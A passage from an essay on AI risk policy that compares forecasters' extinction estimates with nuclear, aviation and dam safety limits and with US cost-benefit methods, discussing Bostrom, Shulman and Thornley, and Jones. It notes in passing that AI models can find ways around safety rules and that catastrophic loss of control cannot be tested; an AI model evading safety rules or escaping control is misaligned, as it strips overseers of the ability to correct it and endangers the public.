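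Measured per hour, aviation rules are less strict than critics of AI tend to assume, and a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would fall within the limit for the whole aircraft. But an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a crash. The FAA's worst category starts at two deaths, with none above it, because no aircraft can kill more than a few thousand people. If the limit for the whole aircraft allows for a crash that kills 300 people, and it tightens in proportion to the death toll, then a 0.38% chance of extinction is about 1.5 million times too high. The objection to low AI estimates is therefore much stronger when it is based on rules that account for the death toll, such as those for dams, than when it is based on aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

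### How a ten-year horizon changes the result

If 0.38% were the chance of extinction in the next ten years, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,600, the same as for a 3% chance over 78 years. That would be nearly four times the British limit for a member of the public. A 3% chance in ten years would be 30 times that limit and three times the higher limit for a nuclear worker.

The choice of period especially affects the comparison for the critics' favourite figure, 1%. A 1% chance of extinction over 78 years is about 1.3 in 10,000 a year, which is only slightly above the individual limit but 13 times the limit for 100 deaths. A 1% chance over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the individual limit and 100 times the limit for 100 deaths.

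AI can also look safer over a shorter horizon, because the superforecasters expected most of the danger to come later. Their yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million up to 2030 is below both British levels for individual risk and far below the limit for 100 deaths. Their yearly risk of 1 in 67,000 for 2030 to 2050 exceeds the limit for 100 deaths, and the 1 in 14,000 after that is seven times the limit. A regulator who believed these forecasters would have found AI acceptable in 2022 but expected it to become unacceptable in the 2030s. By the AI experts' figures, the risk for the years up to 2030 was already 2.5 times the limit.

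Under ONR's draft, operators must assess any period of unusually high risk separately, and they may not justify it only by averaging the risk over a longer period. If the danger from AI is likely to peak in a particular decade, the figures for that decade are the ones to compare with the limits.

For the years up to 2030, the result also depends on how fast AI improves. Assuming rapid progress, the 2026 panel estimated a 1 in 450 chance per year that more than a tenth of humanity dies, which is over 200 times the limit for 100 deaths. Each person's risk would be at least 2 in 10,000 a year, above the individual limit. Assuming slow progress, the panel estimated a 0.08% chance by 2030. That gives each person a risk of at least 2 in 100,000 a year, which is in the tolerable band, but a catastrophe of this size would still be about 18 times as likely as the limit for 100 deaths allows.

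### The probability at which AI would pass

The table converts each limit into a cumulative probability, the highest chance of extinction from AI that would meet the limit if the risk were spread evenly over the period.

| Test | Over 78 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK individual risk, upper limit | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| UK limit for 100 or more deaths | 0.078% | 0.01% |
| UK individual risk, lower level | 0.0078% | 0.001% |
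| US goal for prompt deaths | 0.0039% | 0.0005% |
| UK lower level for 100 or more deaths | 0.00078% | 0.0001% |
| UK limit for 100 deaths, in proportion to deaths | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

A person who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% would have to reject AI on all of these tests. Someone who puts it at 0.5% could accept AI only under the individual limit. An estimate would have to be about a fifth of the median superforecaster's to meet the limit for 100 deaths. The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.088%, slightly above that level, though ONR tells inspectors not to be drawn into arguments over such small differences.

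Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about Lina Khan implies an estimate of 0.015% for an optimist. If that figure refers to extinction by 2100, it would meet both upper limits but still be about twice the level at which British inspectors stop asking for improvements. Fodor's estimate meets every test in the table except the proportional one. That test requires a probability so small that no forecaster could justify it from judgement alone. Showing that AI meets it would take a physical argument, like the one that reassured the scientists at Trinity.

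## Is the comparison with nuclear power and aviation fair?

Each of these comparisons divides a forecaster's subjective estimate of AI risk by a limit that regulators set for particular machines. Defenders of ordinary technology regulation can object that the two numbers are too different to compare.

### Calculated and judged probabilities

Nuclear engineers calculate risk partly from things they have observed, and nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. The IAEA's *The German Risk Study* estimates that a reactor loses its main supply of feedwater about 0.8 times a year, a rate that comes mostly from operating experience. The chance that the safety systems then fail and the core melts is 4 in a million, so this route leads to a core melt about three times in a million years.

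However, only the first of those two numbers comes from experience. Safety systems fail so rarely that engineers have to calculate the rate, which leaves room for judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with an identical plant, Callaway, in Missouri. Some events were calculated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was first estimated to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. AI experts disagree more than this, and they can't settle their differences by inspecting equipment.

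The critics' best reply is that nuclear operators, as Özcan notes, need a licence to build or run a plant and have to prove that it is safe. The US Navy is even stricter about evidence. Its SUBSAFE programme, which Touzet and colleagues describe, certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. The Navy does not accept calculated probabilities for this because nobody can verify them, so it requires measurements, test results and records of the materials used. By that standard, AI developers who lack a reliable probability of catastrophe would still have to provide other evidence of safety.

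Developers would struggle to provide it. According to Touzet and colleagues, a general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to list the possible accidents. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Companies rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out factors affecting its likelihood, such as who might want to attack. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* praises Anthropic for admitting that no test fully reveals what a model can do, but finds that company frameworks fall short of even the basic standards of a mature industry. Koessler and colleagues would still let companies base most decisions on capability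 thresholds for now, because risk estimates are so unreliable, but want them to use explicit risk limits to help set those thresholds.

A regulator who copied the nuclear rule literally might therefore have to refuse every frontier model, which is more than many critics of ordinary regulation want. The rule also assumes a hazard, and while nobody doubts that reactor fuel can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero. So the objection is right about the exact ratios, since nobody has measured AI to be 39 times too dangerous. But it doesn't justify leaving developers alone, because regulators in nuclear power and aviation don't permit the use of a system unless the applicant can show it is safe.

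### Targets that the industries have missed

The nuclear and aviation industries have not always met their safety limits. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents in power reactors up to the end of 2011: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They counted the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them all. The world's reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by then, so the observed rate was about 1 in 3,700 per reactor per year. The first full American risk study, from 1975, had calculated 1 in 20,000, and the American target for core damage is 1 in 10,000.

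Four accidents are a small sample, and Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. That range includes the target but not the 1975 figure of 1 in 20,000. At the 1975 rate, the chance of four or more accidents would have been below 1%, so the world record is clearly worse than that figure. But the 1975 study examined American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different safety features. The United States had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. The chance of at least one was 17% at the 1975 rate, so the American record is compatible with it.

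Reactors may have become safer over time. Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly rate of all known incidents and accidents fell from 1 per 100 reactors in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency uses calculated rates of core damage to show how designs have improved from one generation to the next. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites researchers who say such calculations dramatically underestimate the risk. The French company Areva calculated that its EPR reactor would have one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years, a claim that will be impossible to check from experience for a very long time.

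Aviation's clearest failure is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the aircraft software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, despite the requirement that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing had put a malfunction in a less serious category because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. The fleet had made roughly half a million flights, so the rate was about four crashes per million flights, more than a thousand times the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

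In practice, reactor cores have melted at 5.4 times the rate calculated in 1975. If AI deserved the same leeway as reactors, the British limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people would rise to about 1 in 18,500 a year. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction, 1 in 20,000 a year, would then just meet it, while the AI experts' estimate would still be seven times the limit.

Regulators don't lower a safety target when an industry misses it, though. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash and made Boeing change the software so that it compared readings from two sensors. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. Regulators could correct these mistakes because the damage was limited, which would not be true of an AI catastrophe. The record is a good reason to distrust small differences between an estimate and a limit, but it also suggests that regulators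 should demand a wider margin for technologies they understand even less.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Regulators also consider benefits when they decide how much risk to accept. Nuclear power, for example, can replace coal, which kills people through air pollution. If AI could cure diseases that kill millions, a risk limit set for nuclear power stations might be too strict for AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, has taken this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligent AI to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, so he thinks it is wrong to treat a world without superintelligence as the safe option.

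His simplest model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine improves until everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. By the same reasoning, a 1% risk of extinction would be worth taking for about five extra months of life per person.

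That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk but people keep dying of other causes. By his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and over nine years for a starting risk of 50%. With a starting risk of 3%, waiting makes sense only if research removes more than half of the remaining risk each year.

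Bostrom's model overstates the deaths caused by short delays because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen to give an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of humanity. A delay of a year or two would therefore cause about a third as many deaths as his model implies. With the actual death rate in the formula, waiting at a starting risk of 3% makes sense if research removes about a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

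Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to in *Full speed ahead!*. Häggström adds that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In a reply under the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

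Counting future generations doesn't make every delay worthwhile, because other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity should keep waiting only while safety work reduces the risk from AI faster than those other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

Consent is a bigger problem for the surgery analogy. A heart patient chooses the operation, but an AI company would be choosing for everyone. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites a 1969 estimate by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they take them voluntarily. AI catastrophe, like a reactor accident, is an involuntary risk for nearly everyone, so a nuclear limit is a better guide than a surgeon's success rate.

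The benefits of AI can justify a looser limit, but they don't justify a risk that developers could reasonably avoid. Bostrom's own results support this view. He summarises them as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning rapid progress towards the necessary capability and then, often, a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch if the evidence looks good enough and otherwise keep working, which is close to what a licensing authority does. Bostrom accepts that allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

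### Did strict nuclear rules cost lives?

Some people argue that strict nuclear regulation killed more people than it saved by leaving countries dependent on coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that nuclear power would have saved up to 9.5 million more people if it had kept growing and getting cheaper as it had in its early years. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that closing reactors in Germany had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more.

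These estimates show that nuclear power saves lives when it replaces coal, but they don't show that safety limits held it back. Germany made a political decision to close its reactors, not one based on their failing a numerical test. Lang's figure depends on a hypothetical history in which costs kept falling for decades.

Researchers also disagree about why reactors became so expensive. People who blame regulators point out that rules changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign and replace finished work. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers, though regulation may have caused some of those expenses. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. American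 orders for reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose. South Korea also licensed its reactors, yet built them at falling cost. Regulation was probably one of several causes, and unstable rules may have done more damage than strict ones.

Accidents also held nuclear power back. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the industry's growth slowed dramatically worldwide after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could likewise devastate the whole AI sector, including careful companies. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that this shared risk makes AI companies hostages of one another, and he recommends that they learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. Within a year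 of Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, though they remained under a government regulator. If weak rules lead to an accident that turns the public against AI, people could lose the benefits those rules were meant to protect.

The size of the possible loss also matters. Lang's highest estimate of deaths from the stalling of nuclear power averages roughly 250,000 a year over about four decades. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk implies about 400,000 expected deaths a year, and the AI experts' estimate implies about 3 million. So if strict AI rules caused as many deaths as Lang attributes to the nuclear slowdown, they might not be worth having on the superforecasters' estimate unless they removed most of the risk. The nuclear case is a serious warning against setting a limit without counting the harm it does, but it is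 poor evidence that having limits was the mistake.

### What would the regulated unit be?

A nuclear operator runs a particular reactor, and the British limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people applies to one site. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and no regulator sets a limit on the total number of deaths from electricity. A limit on AI would have to apply to something more definite than the technology as a whole.

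| Regulated unit | Closest counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A type of aircraft | Users can modify a model, connect it to tools or run thousands of copies |
| One developer | A nuclear operator | Ten developers could each meet a limit that they exceed together |
| All developers together | The banking system | No single company is responsible for the total |

The result can reverse if AI is compared with all the world's reactors instead of a single site. If each of the roughly 440 reactors stood on its own site and only just met the British limit, the chance of an accident somewhere that killed 100 or more people would be about 1 in 230 a year. Even the AI experts' 1 in 2,600 for extinction is well below that, but this comparison ignores how many people would die.

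On the other hand, most people live near few reactors or none, while an AI catastrophe could reach them from any developer, so each person faces the combined risk from all developers. Suppose the risk is about 5 in 100,000 a year, as the superforecasters estimate, and comes equally from ten companies. Each company would account for 5 in a million, half the British limit, so all ten would pass even though their combined risk was five times the limit. A regulator could prevent this by dividing the limit among the companies, allowing each 1 in a million. *Marginal risk is BS* similarly argues on LessWrong that there are only three to ten frontier developers, and that dividing an unacceptable risk of extinction by ten is unlikely to make it acceptable.

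In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a limit on risk as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its models' coding might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. In their made-up example, a model that reaches 60% on a test of hacking skill must have a certain level of security, so that the chance of $500 million in damage stays below 1% a year. A regulator could divide a national risk budget among companies in the same way. But it would have to decide what to do when a new company arrived, or when somebody modified an open model that its developer no longer controlled.

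Bank regulation offers another method. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes scoring each model by multiplying the computation used to train it by two factors between 0 and 1. One is its autonomy compared with the most autonomous system so far, and the other is its reach compared with the most widely used system. Models with higher scores would need larger safety buffers, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. Such a score could help divide responsibility, but it wouldn't cap the total, because the autonomy factors wouldn't change if every model became twice as autonomous.

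Some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains the reasoning that one more such model would add little to the total risk, but warns that the practice could increase that risk. For example, if two companies use each other as the baseline, each can justify lowering its standards after the other has done so.

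This objection is right that a rule for a single reactor can't simply be applied to AI as a whole. But a regulator could treat each company as the unit and set requirements for it, since a few companies build the most capable models. The harder problem is measuring each company's share of the risk, which depends on the same uncertain estimates.

### Risks that have no numerical limit

Societies also live with large risks that no regulator has capped. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 1 in 7,000 people worldwide, which is a higher risk than Britain allows for a member of the public near a nuclear plant. People accept this partly because they use the roads themselves, and partly because the deaths come one or a few at a time and leave society intact.

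Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than nuclear power or aviation. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. That is about 1 in 1,900 a year, more than 50 times the British limit for an accident killing 100 people. Governments don't have to show that their arsenals meet a limit, and no authority could withdraw their permission to keep them.

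One unacceptable risk doesn't make a second acceptable, because people have to bear both, though an advocate of ordinary regulation could call it inconsistent to demand more of AI. If the superforecasters are roughly right, both risks are unacceptable. Governments that keep nuclear weapons say that deterrence makes war less likely, so even they don't defend the risk as small enough to ignore. They also don't leave the technology to the market. No company may build a bomb on its own account, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is meant to stop more countries from acquiring one. If nuclear war is the precedent, it favours much stricter control of AI than sector regulators provide.

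The risks of AI might be easier to justify if it also reduced the danger of war, as Bostrom suggests superintelligence could. Developers would need evidence for this benefit, as they would for any other.

### Which parts of the comparison survive

The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction is five times the British limit for 100 deaths. Smaller excesses like this one disappear if we compare AI with the whole nuclear industry or allow it the leeway that reactors have had in practice. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is even less useful for judging AI as a whole.

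The difference in the number of deaths is much harder to explain away. A lenient rule would start from the figure of 1 in 230 a year for all the world's reactors and make the limit only ten times stricter for each hundredfold rise in deaths. The sloping part of the American dam chart makes it a hundred times stricter. For eight billion deaths, the lenient rule still gives a limit of about 1 in 2 million a year, or roughly 0.004% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate is about 100 times that limit, and about 18 times even after the extra allowance for missed targets. Fodor's estimate is within the limit. Anyone who thinks AI would meet such a limit must either put the risk far below what most forecasters do or believe that the number of deaths should hardly affect the limit.

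The comparison also holds for how these industries handle evidence. A regulator could ask AI developers for a safety case and apply ALARP to them, as ONR does with nuclear operators. The regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough when nobody can yet offer a guarantee, and how much a model's benefits should count in its favour.

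## What does ordinary cost-benefit analysis say about a one percent risk?

Before issuing a major safety rule, American agencies compare its cost with the value of the lives it should save. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required this by executive order. Shulman and Thornley (2024) write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that courts have struck down rules for paying too little attention to the results of this analysis. In 2015 the Supreme Court indicated that an agency may not impose costs that significantly exceed the benefits.

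People who want governments to treat AI like other technologies have good reason to accept cost-benefit analysis. It is also more favorable to people with low risk estimates than a risk limit, which a technology either meets or doesn't. In a cost-benefit analysis, if the risk is half as large, a rule that removes a given share of it is worth half as much.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Some researchers ask people directly what they would pay, but American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous work.

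The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) uses $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991 that range from $1.3 million to $30 million. The EPA admits that these estimates are dated, so a result that depends on the exact value deserves little trust.

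### What a tenth of the risk is worth

Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If the risk is 1%, the rule lowers each American's chance of being killed by 0.1 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that prevents 340,000 expected deaths, a benefit of $4.8 trillion at the DOT's value of a statistical life. The table shows the same calculation for other risk estimates.

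| Risk of extinction | Expected American deaths prevented | Value | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts, by 2100) | 1,020,000 | $14.5 trillion | $42,600 |
| 1% | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion | $14,200 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 129,000 | $1.8 trillion | $5,400 |
| 0.01% | 3,400 | $48 billion | $142 |
| 0.0005% (Fodor, by 2120) | 170 | $2.4 billion | $7 |

A rule that cost $100 billion would pass easily at 0.38% and fail at 0.01%.

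These calculations count only deaths in the United States, so they leave out about 96% of the people who would die. They also exclude the value of future generations and of preventing a loss of human control in which nobody dies. As a precedent for counting foreigners, Shulman and Thornley mention that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide.

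Discounting lowers the estimated benefit, because agencies treat a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House tells agencies to try yearly rates of 3% and 7%. The superforecasters expected most of the danger after 2050. If a rule removed a tenth of the risk they forecast in every period, its value would fall from $1.8 trillion to roughly $520 billion at 3% and $150 billion at 7%. The EPA lets analysts raise the value of preventing later deaths to allow for rising incomes, which would offset some of this reduction. The choice of rate still affects the result more than the choice between the two agencies' values of a life.

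The government does not apply cost-benefit analysis evenly. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the EPA will count only the costs to industry when it sets limits on air pollution. An agency that counted only those costs would reject any rule on AI, however likely a catastrophe was.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

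Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley apply the test to the combined risk that nuclear war, a pandemic or AI kills at least five billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

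They propose a decade of precautions costing less than $400 billion, and assume that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five of the world's nine billion people would die in a catastrophe, so the value to 330 million Americans is at least

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

These assumptions are all cautious. The $7 million is the low end of the DOT's range at the time, 7% is the highest discount rate, and the calculation assumes that the government pays at the start of the decade and all the benefits arrive at the end. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the DOT's main value and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The margin is much smaller under a standard common in medicine, which values a year of healthy life at $100,000.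 By that standard, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous number of worlds like this one and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That judgment is an opinion about effectiveness that they don't derive from any measurement.

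AI also plays a small part in the result. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs, of which at most $10 billion would fund research on AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the decade's risk by 1 in 65,000. But research funding restricts nobody, so Narayanan and Kapoor could support it too. Shulman and Thornley do not argue for licences, and they list very cautious regulation of new technology among the burdens of putting future generations first, a policy they think voters would reject.

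### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which considers AI alone, the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

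Money may not remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety for a decade, and then face the risk once. If they spend a share x of their income on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would remove a quarter. He assigns no value to future generations in this case.

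With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. He also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

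These shares of GDP are too high given Jones's own value of life, at least in his March 2025 draft. He puts GDP at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. That is four times the benefit, since reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

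A smaller outlay would also cost more than it is worth. Spending one percent of a year's GDP would cost $850 per person and, on Jones's assumption about effectiveness, reduce the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350. If the calculation counts every year of lost consumption, the best level of spending in his main case is therefore zero. Spending would become worthwhile only if the risk reached about 2.5%, or if each dollar removed about two and a half times as much risk.

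This supports precaution less strongly than Jones's conclusions suggest, but it doesn't show that a 1% risk is too small to bother with. He makes a very pessimistic assumption about how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect that spending less than 1.5% of a year's GDP would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, nearly 30 times the 0.0035 points that Jones's formula gives for 1%. Both analyses start from a serious risk and differ mainly over how much spending can reduce it.

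### Rules that fail or backfire

A rule may also do nothing, or make matters worse. Let V be the value of the rule if it works, and suppose that it otherwise raises the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. If the probability of this is q, the expected value is

(1 − q)V − qV = (1 − 2q)V.

If the harm from backfiring would equal the intended benefit, a one in four chance of backfiring halves the rule's expected value, and a one in two chance reduces it to zero. If the harm would be twice the benefit, a one in three chance is enough to reduce it to zero.

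A rule's cost slightly lowers the acceptable chance that it will backfire. For a rule costing $100 billion, the limit is about 49% if the extinction risk is 1% and 47% if the risk is 0.38%, before discounting. The difference between those two risk estimates therefore hardly affects the decision, while raising the chance of backfiring, q, from 40% to 55% would reverse it.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk, which is to claim that q is above one half. If they are right, no estimate of the danger can justify such restrictions, and a higher estimate makes them look worse. But their arguments concern bans and licences. A duty to test a model or report an accident could also backfire, for instance if customers became careless because a model had passed its test, but it would be hard to argue that this is more likely than not.

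A rule is also worth less when other protections already exist. Shulman and Thornley imagine a dangerous pathogen with a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 points more. If resilience works as well as its advocates hope, it lowers the value of frontier regulation in the same way, and regulation would lower the value of resilience.

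### The price of delay

A safety rule can also hold back useful products. In slides from 2025, Jones considers AI that brings very fast economic growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, people should accept a 33% risk. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or below. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, people should accept a risk of about 25% even under this second assumption.

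About three million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would lead to 1.5 million more deaths. To break even, a rule that caused the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.44 percentage points, nearly half of a 1% risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the rule couldn't break even, because removing the entire risk would save only 1.3 million lives. A month's delay would lead to 125,000 more deaths, just under the 129,000 lives saved by removing a tenth of that risk.

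Here a low estimate does favour lighter rules, but the calculation is generous to AI, partly because it gives every death the same value. Counting years of life would make longer delays acceptable, since most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill every child. The White House guidance in force since early 2025 dates from 2003, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that under this guidance the value of a statistical life should not vary with age, but that agencies are advised to consider counting years of life as well.

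The calculation also assumes that hospitals would have the cures as soon as a developer released the model. If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a few months of testing before release might hardly delay the benefits. Advocates of ordinary regulation can't easily claim both that AI will spread slowly and that a short delay would lead to a great many deaths.

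### From small risks to extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small changes in ordinary risks, and it may not apply to the end of humanity. The EPA notes that people's attitude to a risk depends on factors such as whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic. For most of these factors, it says, researchers have not agreed on how much to adjust the value, or even on whether to raise or lower it.

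People can't pay more than they have, which makes large reductions in risk hard to value. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk is supposedly worth $14,200 to each person, or nearly $57,000 to a family of four. Many families could not pay that, so the $4.8 trillion is probably too high as a measure of what Americans would give up. If the risk is 0.01%, removing a tenth of it is a reduction of 1 in 100,000, worth $142 per person, which is much closer to the choices economists have studied. The money values are therefore most reliable for the lowest risk estimates.

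However, what people pay for their own safety leaves out much of what extinction would destroy. Parents care whether their children survive, and many people care whether humanity does. Shulman and Thornley would count this concern only as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. An average of $5 a year from each American would fund $1.65 billion of long-term protection. Counting only what living people would pay avoids a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in AI as Normal Technology. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad because of all the people who would never be born, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God.

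### Choosing without a probability

These calculations don't work if nobody can give even a rough probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, discusses one alternative in *Maximin* (2020). Under the maximin rule, officials choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein thinks this is usually a terrible way to regulate, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case may be and how much people give up to avoid it. He finds the rule easier to defend when the worst case is catastrophic and officials can't assign probabilities. Even then, he urges caution if the regulation would sacrifice very large gains.

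The maximin rule, which compares policies by their worst outcomes, doesn't help officials choose between strict control of AI and leaving developers alone, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. Under strict control, a licence could fail, or a ban could push development to a country with weaker safeguards. Officials would still have to judge how effective each policy is at making extinction less likely.

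Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, such as stronger cyber defences. That is a good reason to adopt those policies first, but requiring it of every policy considers only the case where the risk is low. A reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A rule whose only benefit was to prevent extinction would fail their condition even if it cost little, just as a fire alarm would fail if it had to be useful in a house that never burns.

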